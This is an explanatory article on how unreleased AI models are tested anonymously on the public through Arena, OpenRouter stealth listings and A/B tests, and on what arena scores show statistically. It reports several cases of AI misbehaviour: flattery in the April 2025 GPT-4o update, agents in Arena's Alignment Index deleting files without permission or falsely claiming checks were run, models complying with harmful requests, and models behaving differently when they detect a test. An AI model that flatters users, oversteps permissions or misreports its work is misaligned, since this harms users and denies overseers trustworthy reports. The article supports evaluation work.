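# Testing unreleased AI models on the public without naming them: safety and evidence

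## How unreleased models are tested on the public without being named

Companies that build AI models often run anonymized public tests, in which members of the public use an unreleased model without learning which one it is. The model may appear under a code name on a website where visitors compare chatbots, under another code name on a platform for programmers, or with no name inside an app that people already use. The provider is the company or laboratory that developed the model and submits it for testing. OpenAI, Google, Xiaomi and Ant Group have all been providers. They use the results to decide what to launch, and the votes from a test can become the launched product's first public score.

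### Checkpoints and variants

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of a long list of numbers that training adjusts in many small steps. Engineers save the list at intervals. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, and a team can run and test it like a finished model.

Shortly before a launch, a developer usually has several checkpoints that could plausibly become the product. Much of the difference among them comes from the last stages of training, which mostly shape how the model answers, including how long its replies are, how readily it refuses, and when it uses a tool such as web search. No setting suits everybody, so teams try more than one. They may also keep a single checkpoint and change what surrounds it, such as the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Variants are the checkpoints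 or configurations of one model that a developer compares before choosing which to release. Tests with an answer key can rank variants on arithmetic or on whether a program runs, but they are much less useful for deciding which of two decent explanations a person would rather read, or whether a variant can handle a stranger's badly organised code.

Outsiders occasionally spot the candidates. In October 2026, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI testing new "Aurora" GPT-Image model on Arena* (2026) described three early versions of an image generator, apparently code-named Aurora, that appeared briefly in OpenAI's programming interface and then in blind comparisons. Testing three versions at once would be consistent with a team still choosing between them. OpenAI had not confirmed the name or the test, so the identification is a guess.

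### A battle in an arena

An arena is a website where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for the better one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. If a model is unreleased, the site shows a code name instead, so the user may well not learn which company made it. The best-known arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026.

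Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, sets out the rules for testing unreleased models. Arena gives each unreleased model its own label and compares it only with publicly available models. At least a fifth of all battles must be between public models, so up to four in five can include an unreleased one. Testing continues until the model's rating stabilizes, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more, or until the provider withdraws the model. Arena then sends the results privately to the provider and removes the model.

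The provider receives the Arena score, a rating that Arena computes from the votes, and conversation data that Arena has run through software to remove personal and sensitive details. A provider may test several variants before a launch if Arena has the capacity. If the provider releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena does not publish scores for models that are never released.

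Only the provider and Arena know what the label stands for. Most conversations end without a vote, so the vote count doesn't show how many people used the model. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had hosted more than 700 million conversations and received more than 82 million votes by June 2026, or between eight and nine conversations per vote. The ratio is probably lower in battles, because some of those conversations took place in modes where visitors pick a named model. Even so, a test that stops at 1,000 votes has probably produced well over 1,000 conversations.

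### A stealth listing

A stealth listing is an unreleased model that a developer platform offers under a code name, often free of charge. OpenRouter, which hosts most of the known examples, passes programmers' requests on to models from many companies. Users choose these models on purpose and can see that the maker is withholding its name. The entry for Crouton Alpha in OpenRouter's *Stealth*, dated 3 November 2026, shows a price of zero, a short description of the model's strengths (coding subtasks and high-volume document analysis) and a notice that the third-party provider "has chosen to remain anonymous during this preview".

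OpenRouter knows who the provider is, but under its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (version of 14 September 2026), users agree that it may decline to tell them. Users pay nothing, and the agreement describes the free access as the return for their data. The provider can receive their prompts and the model's responses, tagged with a scrambled identifier in place of the user's identity. Each listing states whether the provider intends to train on this material. Either the provider or OpenRouter can end the test at any time, with or without notice. When the provider reveals itself, OpenRouter typically puts the real name on the old page, with a link to the released model.

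Such a test has no equivalent of Arena's vote count to set its size. Union Alpha, listed on 16 September 2026, handled about two billion tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) on its first day and more than 100 billion in total by the time the report was written, according to AI前线's Chinese report *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！上线首日跑掉20亿Token，部分网友实测称性能直逼 Astra*. These figures are hard to reconcile because the model was then about a day old. Neither shows how many people used it, since a program that edits code by itself can use millions of tokens for one user.

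### An A/B test inside a product

An A/B test gives randomly chosen users of a live product a different version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The app keeps its usual name and look, but the answers come from an unreleased variant. Users usually see no code name or notice of the change unless the product shows them two answers and asks them to choose.

The company supplies the model, runs the product and judges the results, so nobody outside it needs to know that the variant exists. It also chooses how many users receive the variant. One per cent of a product's 100 million users is a million people, far more than an arena test requires. The company can see whether those users come back the next day, rephrase the question or press the thumbs-down button. The test ends when the company moves everybody to the new version or switches it off, and neither outcome leaves a public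 record unless the company publishes one.

The methods also differ in consent. People who visit an arena or select a stealth model have sought out something experimental, even if they have not read the terms, whereas people in an A/B test opened the app to get a task done.

### The practice since 2024

LMArena says its evaluations with model providers began in March 2024. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site with Berkeley, published a policy whose outline has hardly changed since. In the revision of 31 May 2024, LMSYS promised to list a model under an anonymous label, collect votes until the rating stabilised or the provider withdrew, report the result privately to the provider, and remove the model. The policy already included its clause on anonymous testing on 30 April, when the software developer Simon Willison quoted it on his blog with a particular model in mind (Willison,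 2024).

In late April 2024, an undocumented model appeared on the LMSYS site under the name gpt2-chatbot. The name was odd, since GPT-2 was a long-obsolete OpenAI model from 2019. Willison (2024) wrote in *My notes on gpt2-chatbot* that its answers were comparable to those of GPT-4 Turbo and sometimes better, and he found the lack of transparency "both entertaining and infuriating". Anyone could select the model from a menu, and many people did. It disappeared on 30 April, and LMSYS blamed "unexpectedly high traffic", as Futurism's *Dark Horse* reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had posted about having a soft spot for gpt2, and on 1 May he told an audience at Harvard that the model was not GPT-4.5, according to Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024).

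On 6 May two successors appeared, im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot and im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. Quartz noted that visitors could no longer select them and had to enter battles and hope that one came up. By 8 May an error message had exposed details of OpenAI's own platform, which convinced Willison (*gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, 2024) that the company was behind gpt2-chatbot. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May. According to Creative Collaboration's *Before launching, GPT-4o broke records on chatbot leaderboard under a secret name* (2024), OpenAI employee William Fedus confirmed the same day that a version of GPT-4o had been in the arena as im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot and had reached the highest score on record. The post quoted there gives only that label, but it is reasonable to infer that the other two models were also versions of GPT-4o.

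Later tests on Arena caused less commotion. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the name "summit" before releasing it in August 2025. That month, Arena confirmed that "Nano-Banana" had been the code name of Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

Stealth listings were spreading at the same time. In spring 2025 OpenAI gave OpenRouter an unreleased model for a two-week trial, and it was listed under the names Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) quotes a team member on the hectic day spent removing anything that might identify the source. That July, OpenRouter's *New Stealth Model* (2025) attributed Cypher Alpha to "Cypher Labs" and said in the same line that the company was fictional.

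Chinese developers began using the method regularly in 2026. 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes three cases on OpenRouter. Pony Alpha, which appeared in February, was an early version of GLM-5 from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Hunter Alpha, in March, was an early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. Elephant Alpha, in April, was Ling-2.6-flash, from Ant Group's Inclusion AI team. Alibaba also tested its video model HappyHorse this way that year, as Zhipu did with Ox Alpha. By autumn, lesser-known companies were using the method too. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) records that Union Alpha, which some early users had attributed to OpenAI and others to Zhipu, came from a developer called Unbiased and is now sold as Pareto.

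### How large Arena has become

By spring 2024 LMSYS had collected just over 800,000 votes. A year later the total had passed three million, and LMArena (2025) reported more than 300 pre-release evaluations. In January 2026 LMArena reported 50 million further votes and more than 400 new model evaluations since the previous May, adding "so many codenames!". By June Angelopoulos put the number of monthly visitors at more than ten million. In October the company put the figure at tens of millions, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

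All of these counts come from the company itself. The 400 evaluations reported in January include both released and unreleased models, so they do not show how many anonymized tests Arena ran in that period.

### Why providers leave the name off

Providers and platforms most often say they withhold a model's name because brand affects how users judge it. A famous name makes some users more patient with a model and puts others off before they have typed anything. According to 极客公园, OpenRouter co-founder Alex Atallah explained that in the Quasar Alpha test, the platform and the developer wanted to see how people would use and rate a model without knowing who had made it. Foreign programmers may also be more willing to try a free, unnamed model than a branded one from a company they have heard of but never tried.

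Public testing also exposes a model to more varied questions than a laboratory's own tests, which contain a finite set of questions that its staff know. According to LMArena, around 70 per cent of the prompts on its site each month are new. This makes it hard for a model to do well by memorising answers, though a developer can still learn what kind of answer voters like.

Public use also reveals faults that short tests miss. 极客公园 lists the ones that matter to programmers: the model stalls halfway through a real codebase, calls a tool incorrectly, loses track of the goal as the conversation gets longer, or becomes unreliable at peak hours. A team that learns of such a fault two weeks before launch can still fix it or choose another variant.

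Providers also have motives that they publicize less. Usage during the free period helps them decide whom to sell to and at what price. Secrecy draws attention, as Altman's posts about gpt2 did, and 极客公园 calls anonymity itself a form of marketing. Anonymity also lets a provider withdraw a weak model before anyone connects it with the company.

### Evidence and exposure

Such tests use votes for the more pleasing of two answers, or return visits to an app, as measures of quality, and these may be poor measures. The provider sees the results first and in private, may have tested several variants, and decides which of them to disclose. A score can therefore mislead buyers about the product on sale even if the votes were counted accurately.

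Testing an unnamed model on the public may also be unsafe. Users cannot look up the model's known weaknesses, because the provider has published nothing under the code name, and the provider may not have finished its own safety testing. Arena's published procedure for unreleased models has four steps, from adding the model to removing it, and none of them is a safety check. That leaves the provider to check the model's safety before the public uses it.

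## What arena votes measure and how they become a score

A vote in an arena records which of two answers one visitor preferred. Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking things that people have compared only in pairs. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. The ratings predict how often voters will prefer one AI model's answers to another's. Whether they also reflect accuracy or safety depends on why people vote as they do.

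### From votes to ratings

After reading the two answers, a visitor to Chatbot Arena could vote for either of them, declare a tie, or reject both as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The ranking code counts a win as one, a loss as zero and a tie as half a win for each side. It also counts "both are bad" as a tie, so a vote that two answers are terrible affects the ratings exactly as a tie between two excellent ones does.

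The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a strength, which is a positive number. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A has strength 2 and B has strength 1, voters should prefer A two times in three. Arena reports strengths on the logarithmic scale familiar from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If R_A and R_B are the two ratings, then:

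P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. The higher-rated model's chance rises to about 51.6% with an 11-point lead, 57% with a 50-point lead, and 64% with a 100-point lead. Gaps that look large on a leaderboard can therefore be hard to notice in use. Someone comparing two models 50 points apart would still prefer the lower-rated model's answer about 43% of the time.

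The predicted vote between two models depends only on the gap between their ratings. Adding 100 points to every rating would change no prediction, so a score of 1,450 is meaningful only alongside the other scores on the list. For the same reason, a rating can't show whether a model's answers are good in absolute terms. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked how a changing public judged the same fixed models over many months, and attributes the trend in those judgments to voters' rising standards. If voters become equally strict about both answers, the ratings don't change.

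A computer adjusts all the ratings together until they make the actual votes as probable as possible. At that point, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose an unreleased model plays 500 battles against a model rated 1,500 and wins 250, then plays 500 against a model rated 1,400 and wins 300. Taken alone, the first result suggests a rating of 1,500 and the second suggests 1,470. The rating that predicts 550 wins in total is about 1,486. The calculation treats the 30-point difference as luck, which is reasonable here because chance often produces a difference that large in samples of 500.

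Other formulas would give somewhat different rankings. Chatbot Arena has also used online Elo, which updates both models' ratings after every battle, so the scores depend on the order of the battles. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which researchers compared four ranking methods and found that the choice of method and its implementation could change the results even with identical votes. A provider that wants to compare its own blind test with LMArena's public leaderboard should use the leaderboard code that LMArena published in December 2025.

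### What the calculation assumes

The ratings are sound only if battles are sampled without bias, preferences are transitive, and a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other.

Arena shows new and leading models more often than others. It corrects for this by weighting battles differently, and says the scores remain unbiased however it sets the odds of a pairing. The weighting does not correct for which visitors turn up, what they ask or whether they vote.

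Transitivity means that results against different opponents fit on one scale. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time. Real preferences may not fit on one scale. A could be the best of the three at programming and the worst at poetry, and its single rating would then be an average over whatever mix of prompts visitors brought. A different mix would change the rating even if the model stayed the same.

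If two groups of models never meet in battles, no number of votes within each group can put them on the same scale. Arena requires every battle to include a publicly available model, which links each code-named entry to the rest. Retiring old models removes some of these links. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 205 public models that had all but stopped appearing in battles, against 47 on the site's official list of retirements, and argued that such removals make rankings unreliable when visitors' prompts are also changing. This matters little for a new checkpoint that mostly meets current models, but more for claims about progress over several years, which rely on comparisons with models that no longer appear in battles.

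### How uncertain a score is

Suppose an unreleased model plays 1,000 battles without ties against an equally good opponent of known strength. The observed win rate will differ from 50% by luck, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.58 percentage points. Near an even match, one rating point corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points of win rate. Dividing 1.58 by 0.144 gives a standard error of about 11 rating points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it is about ±22 rating points.

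*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for win rates, because the simple formula used here performs badly when a model wins almost always or almost never. For 500 wins in 1,000, both methods give a range from 46.9% to 53.1%.

| Votes | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Same interval as a win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | ±22 | 46.9% to 53.1% |
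| 4,000 | 5.5 | ±11 | 48.5% to 51.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | ±7 | 49.0% to 51.0% |
| 20,000 | 2.5 | ±5 | 49.3% to 50.7% |

Halving the interval takes four times as many votes. Ties narrow it a little. If 30% of battles end in a tie, 1,000 votes give about ±18. Lopsided matches and opponents with uncertain ratings widen the interval.

Published intervals are close to these figures. On LMArena's leaderboard in early April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had about 2,500 votes and an interval of roughly ±13 points, compared with ±14 from the simple calculation. A preview of xAI's Grok 3 had about 12,400 votes and an interval of roughly ±6, which matches the calculation. LMArena used to obtain its intervals with the bootstrap, which draws random samples from the existing votes, recalculates the ratings each time and measures how much they vary. *Arena-Rank*, the code LMArena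 released in December 2025, replaced this with a direct formula that runs much faster.

Arena now also publishes a rank spread, the range of positions that the intervals allow. For example, a model at 1,450 ± 22 is fourth by score if its rivals stand at 1,480, 1,470, 1,460, 1,440, 1,430 and 1,420, each ± 5. Under the rule that Arena set out in November 2025, its best possible rank is second, because only the leader's interval lies wholly above its own, and its worst is sixth. A press release that called it the fourth-best model would report the list accurately but somewhat overstate the certainty of the model's rank.

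When a team compares two of its own variants, the margin of error for the gap between them is wider than for either score alone. If each variant has 1,000 votes, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±30 points, so a difference of 10 or 20 points is poor grounds for choosing between them. The team should calculate an interval for the difference rather than check whether the two scores' intervals overlap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes models with overlapping intervals as statistically indistinguishable, but that rule is too strict here. Two scores 35 points apart, each with an interval of ±22, overlap even though the gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

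All these intervals account only for random variation in which votes came in, not for a provider publishing the best of many variants, tuning a model to voters' tastes, or rigging votes. The simple calculation also treats every vote as independent, but a few enthusiasts who each vote fifty times on similar prompts provide less information than the same number of independent votes.

### What voters reward

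Longer answers tend to win more votes. In August 2024, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang of LMSYS measured this effect in a blog post, *Does Style Matter?* They added four features of each battle to the Bradley-Terry calculation, namely the differences between the two answers in length and in their use of headings, bold text and lists. This let them estimate each feature's effect on the votes together with the models' strengths. The coefficient for length was 0.249, about eight times the largest coefficient for formatting. If two models were equally strong, an answer longer by one standard deviation of the length measure would win about 56% of the time, the same rate that a lead of about 43 points in score would produce.

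This method, known as style control, estimates how a model would have scored if its answers had matched its opponents' in length and formatting. In the 2024 data, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025.

Style control estimates the effect of features such as length from ordinary battles, not from an experiment that varied length alone. Longer answers often contain more, and a reader may be right to prefer them. Style control therefore removes some credit that a model deserves along with some that it does not, and the votes alone cannot separate the two. It also corrects only for features that someone has measured and included in the calculation, which leaves out a confident manner, flattery and well-hidden mistakes.

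Confident writing makes mistakes harder to see. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), instructed models to write more or less assertively and asked people to mark the errors. Readers reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than the answers contained. The study also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

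Agreeing with the user also helps an answer win. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They used a language model to label how the answers in each pair differed, then estimated which features predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's existing beliefs was among the strongest predictors. Arena visitors differ from crowdworkers following instructions, because they ask their own questions and may care more about the answers. Still, the finding gives some reason to expect the same tendency in arenas, where people judge answers that confirm or contradict their own opinions.

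The best evidence on how well visitors spot factual errors comes from the site's own introductory paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Graduate students at Berkeley judged a sample of battles again, taking time to check the facts. Visitors' votes matched the students' judgements in 72% to 83% of cases, while the students agreed with one another in roughly 79% to 90%. Visitors were therefore somewhat less reliable than careful readers but far better than guesswork. However, the students were comparing GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models, and recent models probably make errors that are harder to catch.

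In July 2026 Arena published a much larger check, *Factuality in the Arena*. Its software extracted more than two million factual claims from real conversations, including about 130,000 text battles, and automated search agents estimated whether each claim was true. The agents rated 87% of the claims in text battles as true, and answers averaged five claims each. If errors fell at random, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one error. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality. Anthropic's models tended to do better on preference, while OpenAI's newest models tended to do better on factuality. The correlation compares models' averages, so it doesn't show how often visitors chose the less accurate of the two answers in a battle.

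Arena now offers a ranking that combines votes with factuality, which has a weight of 25% by default. A model loses a factual comparison if it makes false claims and its opponent makes none, but it is never penalised for making no checkable claims. Votes discourage models from being evasive, since voters dislike evasive answers. Readers have to switch the factuality adjustment on, so a headline Arena score normally leaves it out.

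### Who votes and what they ask

Little is known about the voters. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, according to the paper *Chatbot Arena*. Their conversations covered more than 100 languages, but 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese. Automated sorting of the prompts produced 600 topics, the largest of which accounted for about 1% of prompts. *Chatbot Arena* describes the users as probably mostly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. The audience is now far larger and presumably more ordinary, but it still consists of people who chose to visit, not a sample recruited to represent any population.

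For a provider, the mismatch with its own customers matters more than the mismatch with the general public. A company building an assistant for tax accountants learns little from a score averaged over jokes, homework and website designs. Users can filter Arena's leaderboards by occupation and for expert prompts, which helps if the model has enough votes in the relevant category. If only 100 of a test's 1,000 votes fall into that category, the interval is about ±68 points, wide enough to hide almost any difference between current models.

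Replacing the visitors with AI judges would make votes easier to collect but add another bias. In September 2026 Arena reported that language models acting as judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did.

### Why a high score is weak evidence of safety

A model can be popular and still give dangerous help to the rare person who asks for it. Most visitors ask harmless questions, and their votes show which harmless answer they preferred. *Chatbot Arena* acknowledged that it assessed helpfulness but not safety.

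When someone asks for something harmful, the vote may favor the more harmful answer, because the person who wanted the information judges the answers. Stefan Pasch examined nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) and found that answers refusing on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers. The gap was smaller for highly sensitive requests, such as those involving illegal content. A developer that relied only on votes would still tend to choose the variant that refused less.

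The other difficulty is sample size. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 answers from a test and find no harmful ones. If the true rate of harmful answers were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a rate of up to 0.3% is still compatible with the result. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/n after n trials without the event. A model could pass this test and still give 3,000 harmful answers a day in a product that answers a million questions a day. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, reviewers would need to read 300,000 answers and find none harmful.

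Even that overstates what an arena test provides. A vote is no sign that anybody checked the answer for harm, and the limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Arena's own data suggest how few of those would be useful. For a safety test in December 2026, it picked 735 requests that a model ought to refuse from 180,000 real conversations, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). That is about four per thousand, though Arena may have left out other harmful requests. If a model refuses all four, its true rate of compliance with such requests could still be as high as 53%. (With so few trials the rule of three is too crude, and this figure comes from the full formula.)

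Safety tests avoid this problem by deliberately choosing difficult prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduces an index that combines four public tests with a new one. The public tests measure whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, while the new test uses common techniques for breaking down refusals. A few hundred such prompts can reveal more about misuse than many thousands of ordinary battles.

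### Arena's Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which ranks models directly on bad behaviour. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions with agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a file system or a web browser. The index covers actions that the user did not ask for, statements or facts attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task, which Arena calls deceptive completion. Arena reported that alignment was improving from one generation to the next, but that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had never performed. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

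The index addresses part of the objection by counting the behaviour itself. A simple preference vote would reward deception, because a user may well be pleased with a tidy report of a check that never took place. Real sessions also have an advantage over invented tests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes such tests as sometimes narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable to a model as tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test has less chance to hide its usual behaviour in a user's real project.

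The sessions provide little evidence about rare failures or deliberate misuse. If the 90,000 sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300, so by the rule of three a failure that never appeared could still occur in roughly one session in 1,100. Few users sought help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and the published categories concern whether a model did what its user wanted, so a model that carried out a criminal's instructions could score well. The results also reflect the combination of the model and its harness, the software that gives it tools and runs its steps, and a provider may launch the same model with a different harness.

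The index also comes too late to help decide whether to give the public access to a model, because every session it draws on involves someone already using that model.

Arena's safety test of 3 December avoids both the wait and the shortage of harmful requests. It gave 735 requests about cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy to 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model received every request five times in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection or real accounts, and other AI models graded the results. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

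Making the same request five times raised the average compliance rate to 28.8%, and MiniMax's to 68.3%. If MiniMax's failures to refuse had been spread randomly across requests, its rate would have been about 95%, so the model seems to have consistently refused some requests and repeatedly complied with others. 凤凰网科技 also reports that in 29.5% of cases a model took an action before refusing, which a reviewer who read only the final message would miss.

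The December results are a preview. The tests included no closed commercial models, and no human user pressed the model after a refusal. Arena plans to test closed models next, but a provider can already run the same kind of sandbox test on an unreleased checkpoint before submitting it for votes.

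## What A/B tests on live users measure

An A/B test inside a product can follow what users do over several days, while an Arena vote compares two answers. In April 2025 OpenAI ran such a test on an update to ChatGPT. Users liked the new version and OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas.

### How the experiment works

Software assigns each eligible user at random to a test group, which gets the new variant, or to a control group, which keeps the current one. The company records the same behaviour in both groups for a fixed period and compares the averages.

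Meta gives an unusually detailed account of its method in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes tests of successive models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each group typically received 10% of traffic, and each test lasted seven days. Meta had two main measures, engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of time units in the test, such as days, in which a user engaged with the product. If one user chats on two of the seven days and another on five, their average breadth is 50%. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Meta reports both as lift, the percentage difference from the control group, so a breadth of 21% compared with 20% in the control group is a lift of 5%.

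Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception, version 12, left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. Before the live test, a reward model (a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer) had scored version 12 higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users, so its scores did not predict the drop in depth.

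OpenAI has described three kinds of measure for ChatGPT: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Ratings come only from people who choose to give them. Side-by-side comparisons resemble arena battles and share their bias towards pleasing answers. Patterns of use, such as return visits, cover everyone in the test, but people also return to an assistant that left the job half done. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, raises the possibility that a model could teach less in each session so that the user returns more often.

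A team should write down its decision rule before the test starts: which measure it will use, how long the test will run, how large a gain justifies a launch, and what would stop the test early. Otherwise somebody will find a favourable number to cite. With 20 unrelated measures and the usual 5% threshold, about one will look significant by luck. Checking the results every morning and stopping at the first good one also produces false successes.

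The number of users a test needs depends on the smallest change the company wants to detect. Suppose half of all users return the next day, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share. It needs about 157,000 users in each group to detect a rise of half a percentage point, but only about 1,600 to detect a rise of five points.

### What random assignment establishes

An A/B test assigns each user a version at random, so two large groups start out much alike in age, mood and habits. If their behaviour then differs by more than chance would explain, the difference between the versions caused it. Comparing usage before and after a launch can't establish the cause, since usage also rises when schools reopen or a competitor's product fails.

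The conclusion of an A/B test covers only what the company measured, among the users it tested, for as long as it tested them. The result applies to the variant as a whole, so if an update combines five changes, the test can't show which of them mattered. It is also relative to the control, so a variant can win because the current version is bad.

Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are also less reliable when a measure leaves people out. Meta's depth measure counts only users who engaged, so a variant that attracted many casual users could lower average depth even if nobody chatted less than before. Including people with zero engagement avoids this problem.

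Another Meta experiment shows that a sound test can favour a model with a bad habit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how strongly training favoured answers likely to earn a heart emoji. Users give a heart to roughly one message in a thousand. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with a moderate emphasis on hearts earned 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and the version with the strongest emphasis earned 28% more.

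The 28% gain is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain. It amounts to about 97 extra hearts per million messages, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 187. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats hearts from the same user as independent. If the true standard error were 8% larger than calculated, the gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

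Although hearts increased, a separate automated score for helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the strongest. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the strongest version said goodbye more often, sometimes before the user had finished. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its responses, against 0.72% for the baseline. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, so training had favoured responses that said goodbye.

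### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. Staff called the version released in late March 2025 GG. The New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many candidates for the next update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI gave these to some of its users in an A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one candidate, later known as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

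According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with users or flattery of them, at the expense of accuracy or good advice).

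OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use stored prompts instead of live users, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Some expert testers nevertheless said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, although the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, managers gave more weight to several favourable numbers than to an impression.

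The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately. One of them asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious reports. One user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

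By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it called the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledged that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

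The rollback restored GG, one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. If the control group in April was using GG, the test compared a sycophantic model with a more sycophantic one. Every small step towards flattery could pass a series of such tests, because each test compares a new version only with the one before.

### Why the test favoured the fault

OpenAI had used thumbs ratings to train HH and then counted thumbs ratings among the reasons to launch it. A model trained to win approval will usually win more of it, so the test largely confirmed that the training had worked. Choosing between finished variants influences behaviour much less than training does. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* estimates that the choice provides one bit of information, a yes or no, per proposed update. In this case, however, training and the choice of variant both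 favoured behaviour that won users' approval.

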